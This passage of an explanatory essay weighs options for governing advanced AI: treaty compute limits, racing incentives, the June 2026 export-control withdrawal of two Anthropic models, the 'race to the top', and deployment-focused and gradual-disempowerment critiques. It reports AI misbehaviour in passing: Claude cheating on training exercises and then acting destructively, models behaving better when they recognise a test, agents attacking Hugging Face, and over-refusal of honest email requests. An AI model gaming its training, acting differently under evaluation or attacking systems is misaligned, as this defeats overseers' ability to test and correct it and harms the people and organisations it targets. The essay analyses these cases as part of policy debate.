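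The real times are probably longer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. His example, which uses invented numbers, is a method that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Gains that developers measure at the frontier may therefore do less for someone with 100 chips. The treaty's research limits would also slow the fall in the requirement, even if some people broke them. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of six, a hundredfold fall would take eleven years.

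But governments don't have those limits now, so a treaty threshold becomes less effective even before anyone signs it. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 6 × 10²⁴ did when Scher and colleagues published their draft. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

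In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The next day a pseudonymous forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need.

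Both have a point. A legal limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of that year's Claude models. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, and Kaplan's figure doesn't show that anyone could build such models within that limit. But the figure does mean that a secret project would need fewer chips than many people had assumed, so it would be easier to hide.

Governments could try to limit something closer to capability. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pretraining loss falls with better algorithms as well as with more computing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it has fallen about seven times faster at OpenAI since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

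But loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more of this later training, which Kaplan thinks could bring other risks. MIRI's treaty avoids that loophole by counting the operations in both stages. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do. This is a better guide to danger, but by then the model exists and somebody may already have copied it.

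### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, and they expect most to follow if the United States and China lead. Only countries that joined could buy AI chips, and their purchases and use would be supervised.

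A harder problem is whether the United States and China would want to stop. Grace examines this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Under these rules, both should build. Grace then considers a version in which any building brings a 50% chance of a catastrophe, where each player loses 10 units and neither takes anything from the other. A lone builder now loses 1 unit on average, so a player who is sure the other will hold back should hold back too. But a player who expects the other to build should also build, because that brings an average loss of 6 units, compared with 10 for holding back.

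Grace invented the numbers in her game, and the result depends heavily on them. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a lone builder would expect to gain 7 units, and the players would race again. Yet the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction meant losing 100 units instead of 10, a lone builder facing the same 10% risk would expect to lose 2, and would do better to hold back as long as the other player did. So leaders are strongly tempted to break an agreement only if they think the danger is small or that they would not suffer from it.

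Inspections are valuable in this version of the game because they let each side see that the other is holding back. They would do little to restrain a government that thinks the risk is one in a thousand. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

If a country built anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the work by other means. Barnett says extreme cases might require military force. These threats might deter a small country with one large data centre, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, which have the most computing power and have nuclear weapons. A treaty between those two would last only while each preferred it to a race, whatever powers it gave the inspectors.

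### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Governments can already stop the release of a model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company then needed a licence before giving access to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models that day.

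The department used a power it normally applies to shipments of chips and chip-making equipment. It did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to get round the models' safety controls. The company considered these workarounds minor and common to other developers' models. The department lifted the order on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Fable was available worldwide again, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

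So a government can take a leading model off the market with one letter and no new law, if the company is based in its country. Anthropic complied within hours, which counts against the view that AI companies have become too powerful for governments to restrain. But the order restricted access to two finished models. Anthropic could go on training their successors, though presumably with less help from its foreign staff, and Chinese companies could carry on as before.

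Development is also harder to police than release, because millions of people notice when a chatbot disappears but few outsiders can tell what the chips in a data centre are doing. A model that customers can't use may still help its developer build the next one. If Fable had been an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, the letter would have come too late to stop people from using it.

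The order provides one precedent for a halt. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and Scher and colleagues had already named that rule as one way to restrict AI research. The June letter applied the same idea to AI models. The United States therefore has some of the legal powers it would need for a halt, but it lacks the inspectors and a way to know what other countries are doing.

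### Power and lost benefits

The order also gives opponents of a halt reason to worry that a government able to stop any model in secret could use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), lawyers called the order's breadth unprecedented and complained that the government had published neither its reasons nor its legal basis. Some people suspected officials of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had declared it a supply-chain risk in February. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

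MIRI's treaty would create much greater powers. American university researchers who wanted to train a medium-sized model would need a Chinese government inspector's approval, unless the project fell under an exemption. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This is a good answer to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see the treaty as a permanent surveillance system built to prevent something that may never happen. Narrower powers and published reasons for each decision would reduce the danger of abuse, and the United States could adopt both without waiting for a treaty.

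A long halt would also deprive people of whatever better models might have discovered. Grace thinks specialised systems, which the treaty would allow, might deliver much of the medical progress people hope for, but general-purpose models might well find cures that specialised ones would miss. Suppose a halt lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 400 million lives on average. If better AI would have saved ten million lives a year, the halt could last up to 40 years before it lost more lives than it saved, counting only people alive today. If the halt lowers the chance by only half a point, the limit is four years. A halt lasting decades therefore makes sense only if the risk is large and the halt would remove a good part of it.

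Slowing AI would sacrifice less than stopping it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies move computing away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, such research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and just over half of the computing goes to serving customers. Companies would log what each chip does, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that the simplest version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for a slowdown but not for a halt. At a company with a million H100s, a 6% error could hide the work of 60,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks.

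## The case for steering through safety research

People who want to halt AI and people who think a halt is impossible can agree that safety research is worth doing. Supporters of steering also think that researchers can make AI safe enough while companies keep building it, and that one careful company can make even its rivals' models safer.

### From one company to the whole industry

Amodei calls this influence on rivals a "race to the top", and he explained how it should work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, which competitors can use. Its good practices attract talented researchers, so other employers adopt those practices to compete for the same people. It also publishes detailed accounts of the risks it finds, which help the public oversee the industry.

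Amodei's best example is hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. A rival can therefore copy a safety measure for entirely selfish reasons, a process Amodei compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

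Safety can also help a company sell its models. Lenders must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, so a bank can't leave these to a model that nobody understands. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei said Anthropic would try to profit from explaining what its models do, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in the same research. His clearest example of a method that has already spread is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written statement of values. He says other companies have adopted parts of it.

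If the process works, most of the benefit comes from other companies' models. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in any year, and one of them invents a method that halves the chance. If only the inventor uses it, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.10 a year to 0.09. If all five use it, it falls to 0.05, and four-fifths of the improvement comes from the rivals. This is why Amodei would rather influence the industry than leave it.

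### The order of inventions

Steering also has a more general justification, called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the overall speed. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, including Dafoe, developed it in a 2022 paper. They pointed out that one technology can lower the risk from another by making it safer, defending people against its effects, or replacing it with something less dangerous. For AI, these might be a tool that detects when a model is lying, software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them, and a specialised model that designs drugs but can't do much else.

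Steering through safety research appeals to people who think nobody can change the overall speed of AI progress. Suppose a dangerous model will inevitably arrive in 2032, and the tools to check it would normally arrive in 2034. Doubling the number of people working on the tools might bring them forward to 2031. This is consistent with Dafoe's account of competition, since competition doesn't determine whether the safeguards come before or after the model.

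In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) used similar reasoning to explain why he talked so much about danger. He thought markets would deliver the basic technology and many of its benefits anyway, but that people's actions could greatly change the risks. He claimed only that an extra hour was best spent on the risks.

It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train an AI system using people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They hoped this would help people control AI. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to want it, which drew a lot of money into the AI race. Research that helps banks trust AI models could have a similar effect. The case for differential development depends on such work protecting people more than it speeds up AI, and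 often nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

### Boilers and models

Many engineers see AI as one more machine that people will make safe by testing it, finding out why it fails and fixing it. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state made rules for building and inspecting boilers rather than banning them, the country's mechanical engineers published their own code in 1915, and boilers became much safer. On this view, a moratorium on AI would be a mistake because engineers learn how machines fail by running them.

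Amodei accepts much of this. In January 2026 he rejected the claim that AI is bound to seek power, which he thought rested on a vague argument that people had mistaken for proof. He expected models to go wrong in many odd ways, each of which developers could fix once they knew about it. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but left it able to, and it cheated. It then behaved destructively in other ways, apparently because it had learned to see itself as bad. The researchers solved this by instead telling it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the exercises.

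An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a boiler's steel plates will burst, but nobody can do anything similar for a large AI model. Its developers set up the training, which produces billions of numbers that no one chose. Testing is also less reliable for a model than for a boiler, because a model can behave better when it recognises a test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When the company's researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it no longer treated a test as a test, its behaviour got worse.

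For this reason Amodei puts much of his hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers look for combinations of the model's artificial neurons that correspond to ideas people can recognise, and strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. By April 2025 they had found more than 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. He wanted a kind of brain scan that would show whether a model tended to lie or seek power, even if it had passed every test.

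Amodei thought the scan would probably take five to ten years. In the same essay, he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, the scan would come about three to nine years too late. He hoped that limits on selling chips to China might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, which they could spend on interpretability before going further, but even two years would not close a three-year gap. Anthropic also had a nearer goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that researchers still understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

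So by Amodei's own dates, safety researchers needed either much faster progress or much more time. In 2025 he mostly asked for faster progress.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

In April 2025 he summarized the position as "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the technology's progress "inexorable", but said people could choose the order in which they built things, what they used AI for and how they introduced it to society.

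By January 2026 Amodei had a fuller argument for the first half of that sentence. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its invention was probably inevitable once people had the transistor, and perhaps once they controlled fire. If one company refused to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them not to. He thought democracies could achieve at most a "slight moderation", by keeping chips from their rivals and using the resulting lead to build more carefully.

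Amodei also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and the risks they found. By June he had decided that such laws were not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

In September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

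Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't show that one has become easier to achieve. China had as much to gain from AI in September as in January. Amodei may have concluded that the danger was now great enough to justify trying something that would probably fail, or that fear would make governments more willing to cooperate. Either way, his earlier view that AI couldn't be slowed was less firm than it sounded. His new plan started with letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, which the company could do alone.

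Amodei does not think people were right to ask for a pause in 2023. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers are learning a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

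Even if safety researchers need capable models to study, the pause proposed in 2023 might have been useful. The letter's signatories also wanted time to set up regulators, outside audits and rules on liability. That work is slow, and it doesn't depend on having a capable model.

In Part 2, Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are too great to give up, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore still thinks that somebody will build advanced AI and that no single company can prevent it. But he no longer believes that companies and governments can't slow it down together.

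### When leading makes things worse

Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to balance the two, and that it has surely made many mistakes but has been right overall.

Nobody can check that judgement precisely, because it depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed. But a simple calculation shows what it requires. Suppose each extra year of safety research before AI becomes critically dangerous lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10%. A company that brings that point forward by six months then raises the chance by about 5%, and its good example has to lower it by more than that for the company to reduce the risk overall. If each year of research lowers the chance by 30% instead, the same six months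 raises it by about 20%. The more useful safety research is, the more harm a leading company does by leaving less time for it.

Some good practices also spread more easily than others. A company that copies a published training method loses nothing and may get a better product. If it copies a rival's decision to hold a model back for three months, it loses three months of sales, so it would do better to keep selling while the rival waits. Job candidates can read a company's published promises, but they can't see how carefully its staff investigate a worrying test result. Competition for staff and customers will therefore tend to spread safety measures that are cheap and visible, though AI may also need some that are expensive and hard for outsiders to see.

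Amodei recognised part of this in January. He wrote that some AI companies had shown "disturbing negligence" about models that sexualise children, which made him doubt they would deal with harder dangers. The worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones behave well, and he expected commercial pressure to grow. He concluded that "the only solution is legislation". This is a large concession, because a law would add little if the race to the top worked on every company.

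The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz follows Anthropic closely and is neither a loyal supporter nor an opponent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. He writes that Anthropic looks good to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, while people who think the problems are much harder see grim prospects whoever is in charge.

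### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They say it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, and the share sale had raised over $81 billion.

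The signatories want very different things. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty to halt AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement. The statement is good evidence that many people who disagree about AI distrust Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about whether steering can work, since its signatories could not agree on what to do instead.

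One of the charges does bear directly on the race to the top. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's objection that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. A company that hopes others will copy its safety practices has to keep demanding commitments like these. When the company best known for safety gives one up, it sets the opposite example for its rivals. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a lone pause would only have handed the lead to someone less careful. If so, the race to the top can't do much about the decisions that matter most.

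Amodei had already defended Anthropic's record in October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the company had held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away customers under Chinese control. In Part 2, published twelve days after the statement, he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that a race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

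He announced new restrictions at the same time. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

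These sacrifices are real, and they are better evidence than any list of past decisions could be that Anthropic's talk of safety is more than branding. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei thinks the law should impose. Apparently, a company that believes in a precaution, and whose leader has just argued for it in public, will adopt only part of it on its own.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have been rewarding caution, as Amodei's theory predicts, or responding to the safety branding that the signatories complain about, but one morning of trading is too little evidence to tell which.

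### What research can't do alone

Amodei never claimed that safety research would be enough. His January essay lists five kinds of danger, and the first is that AI systems might act against people. The second is that people might use AI to cause mass destruction, and he begins discussing it by supposing that researchers have solved the first. The other three are that governments or companies might use AI to seize power, that AI might put large numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth, and that rapid change might have unforeseen effects. Better safeguards can make some misuse harder, but he proposes taxes, not better training methods, to deal with an economy in which a few people own nearly everything.

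In January, Amodei thought that research, together with modest laws, had a good chance of dealing with the danger from AI systems themselves. Since September he has thought that even this requires slower progress in capabilities. More money and more researchers would still help, but they alone can't give a company enough time to learn how a new model fails before it starts using that model to build the next one.

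Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its head, proposed that everyone slow down. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work without losing commercial advantage, which appeals more to the leader than to a company that is behind. That is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

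Amodei shares some of this distrust of his own industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he named AI companies as a source of danger, because they control the data centres and the best models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Alignment research offers little protection against a company that wants to manipulate its users, since a perfectly obedient model would be more useful to it than a flawed one.

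## The case that deployment choices and incentives matter more

A model that does exactly what its user wants can still help a fraudster, or an insurer looking for reasons to refuse claims. Some critics of the steering argument therefore think safety research matters less than deployment choices and the incentives behind them. They give different reasons and disagree about how much is at stake.

### The same email twice

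In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, only by refusing to write any emails. Suppose an email reminds an employee that a project is due and asks her to open an attachment. The same wording could accompany the real project schedule or a program that steals her passwords, and the model isn't given the attachment, because the fraudster adds it afterwards.

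If a model refused suspected fraudsters, it would also turn away many honest people. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 of every million requests for a persuasive email, and the model refuses 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. It would refuse 900 requests from fraudsters and almost 50,000 from other people, or about 55 for each fraudulent one. The fraudsters could then reword their requests and try again.

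The same difficulty arises with other kinds of misuse. Most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories, then add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first also listed nonconsensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented.

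They would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives. An email scanner can examine the link the model never saw, and it also catches phishing emails that people wrote themselves. A company that runs a model for its customers can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more about someone's intentions than a single request.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and changes in AI have strengthened the point. A chatbot in 2024 typically only wrote a phishing email. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, might now also choose the victim, build the false login page and use the stolen password, which gives it plenty of evidence of fraud. An attacker can hide the plan by splitting it into steps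 that look harmless. But that takes skill, and the criminals whom AI helps most may have little, so training models to refuse probably stops many amateurs, though few professionals.

### How long adoption takes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so people have many chances to intervene after a laboratory announces a new model. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method such as the language model, building products with it, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. If they are right, the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than both sides of the dispute over halting AI assume.

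Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

People have tried AI much faster than they have reorganised their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Figures from late 2026 show a similar gap. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reported that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few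 times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

These figures are evidence against predictions that AI would have transformed most workplaces by now. They are a weaker guide to the next few years, because AI may itself help companies adopt it, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory.

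Part of the delay comes from caution. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. Regulators can require such caution where companies lack it. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. More recently, Cruise fell behind Waymo, a more careful rival, largely because regulators revoked Cruise's licence to run driverless cars. Social media companies faced less pressure because it is much harder to prove that an algorithm harmed someone than that a car did.

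Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who have no staff to retrain and no regulator to satisfy. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its risks called for extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well governments prepare.

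### Who gains from a machine

Slow adoption gives people time to choose, but some people have far more say than others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023) argue in *Power and Progress* that powerful people decide which technologies to develop and how to use them, and tend to choose what benefits themselves. Everyone else shares in the gains only when they have enough power to demand it.

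One of their main examples is the British textile industry. In the late eighteenth century, new machines made cotton thread much cheaper. Weavers still worked by hand, and for some years they earned well because there was so much thread to weave. But more people took up weaving, and factory owners began to install power looms, which women and children could tend for low wages. Hand weavers' earnings fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century. The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and in 1808 it refused. When textile workers smashed machines, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. Unions were illegal until 1824, and very few workers could vote. The average working year in Britain grew by about a fifth between 1760 and 1830, while wages bought little more than before.

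Wages began to rise substantially around the 1840s. Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons. Railways and other new industries created many jobs, whereas textile machines had mainly replaced skilled workers. Workers also gained more power to demand a share of the profits as unions grew stronger and more men won the vote. A determinist might answer that higher productivity simply needed time to raise wages, and economic historians still disagree about when wages started to rise. Even if the determinist is right, many people who were weaving in 1810 died before they could benefit.

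Acemoglu and Johnson think current incentives push companies to use AI to replace workers even when it does the job no better. By their estimate, American companies pay over 25% in tax on what they spend on workers, but under 5% on equipment and software. At rates of 25% and 5%, a company that pays a clerk $40,000 spends $50,000 in all, so it would save money by replacing her with equally good software that costs less than about $47,600 before tax. Safety researchers can do nothing about this, but a legislature could change the tax rates.

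Karpf likewise thinks that the path of any new technology "bends toward money", and that regulation can change which uses are profitable. This is why he objects to letting AI companies design their own oversight. Amodei compared the outside evaluators in his plan to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who worked alongside those employees for $80,000 would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and might not want to offend a future employer in the meantime.

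Karpf would rather have government agencies enforce the rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. But moving decisions from companies to governments helps the public only if the public has some influence over the government. Parliament had the power to protect the weavers, and it sided with the factory owners instead.

### When every system obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that influence without any AI system rebelling. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people in order to function, which may matter more. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Rulers need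 taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat them. Cultures depend on people too, since even a destructive ideology needs living believers.

They then suppose that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Each employer has a good reason to use it, and those who refuse lose business to those who adopt it. A small example shows how this can go wrong even if the AI works perfectly. Ten companies in a town each pay $100,000 a month in wages, and the workers spend all of it at the ten companies, in equal shares. One company replaces its staff with AI that costs $40,000 a month. It saves $60,000 and loses $10,000 in sales to its former workers, so it gains $50,000, while the other nine lose $10,000 each. If all ten do the same, each saves $60,000 but loses $100,000 in sales, leaving it $40,000 worse off.

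The owners and the AI supplier will spend the savings on something, and if they spend them in the town, sales may hold up. But the town will then produce what they want, and the former workers will have little influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues think economic activity could increasingly serve the needs of AI systems, such as more data centres, even while the economy appears to thrive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore neglect their citizens. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders to attack a crowd. Companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so people's loss of economic influence would also weaken their influence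 over politics and culture. In the worst case, people could no longer get the land, energy and food they need to survive.

Gradual change isn't necessarily safe. It gives people time to respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but there may be no single step alarming enough to make them do so.

The early steps of this argument are much more convincing than the last ones. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. Countries that strengthen their institutions before AI revenue arrives might do equally well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a large assumption, because widespread unrest or failing institutions could disrupt the trade and factories that supply AI chips.

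Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that human work will become unnecessary. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They share the worry that AI will increase inequality and concentrate power, but think this is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Better alignment might also help more than Kulveit and colleagues allow. A model loyal to its user could warn her that a proposed law would weaken her vote, and help thousands of people organise against it. But a warning would not save a company from going bankrupt because it alone had kept its staff. Saving it would require a law that changed what its competitors could do.

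### What a deployer cannot choose

A hospital can choose a safe use for a model only if one exists, and that often depends on safety research. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, with no sign of which ones. Nurses would have to check every answer to find the 100 errors. At two minutes per answer, that would take about 42 nurses working eight-hour shifts. If researchers found a way for the model to flag the 5% of answers that contain nearly all its errors, about two nurses could check them. A hospital is unlikely to hire 42 nurses for this, so without the research it would have to give up the chatbot or accept the errors.

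Narayanan and Kapoor accept the need for technical work like this. They also warn that people whose job is to approve everything an AI system does may end up approving it automatically, so even the hospital with 42 nurses might miss many errors.

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of its later choices about how it is used. Because people can run the model on their own computers, the developer can't watch their accounts for signs of fraud or report misuse, which removes one of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2024. People who download the model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

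Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless oppose restricting access to powerful models. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to achieve anything. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, by measures such as finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These measures work no matter who built the attacker's model. But they admit that governments have done little so far. A few months is not long to repair a country's hospital computers, so a restriction that delays access by even that long may be worth having while the repairs go on.

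The deployment view is least convincing when a model does harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a dangerous system would fail early and its owners would shut it down. But a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. And a developer that uses a new model for its own research can skip most of the steps that slow adoption elsewhere. A few people at the company decide on this internal use, often before customers or courts know the model exists.

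Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that their framework was correct "unless and until" something of that kind broke the pattern of earlier technologies. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it.

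### How much is settled

People who emphasise deployment can agree with determinists that AI will keep advancing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI "is not going away", and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think many heads of AI companies are wrong to assume that those capabilities determine how people will live, as are some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing progress in the laboratory. They are almost as critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want to fit AI around them. If AI finds new drugs faster than anyone can test them, they would instead look for safe ways to speed up the tests.

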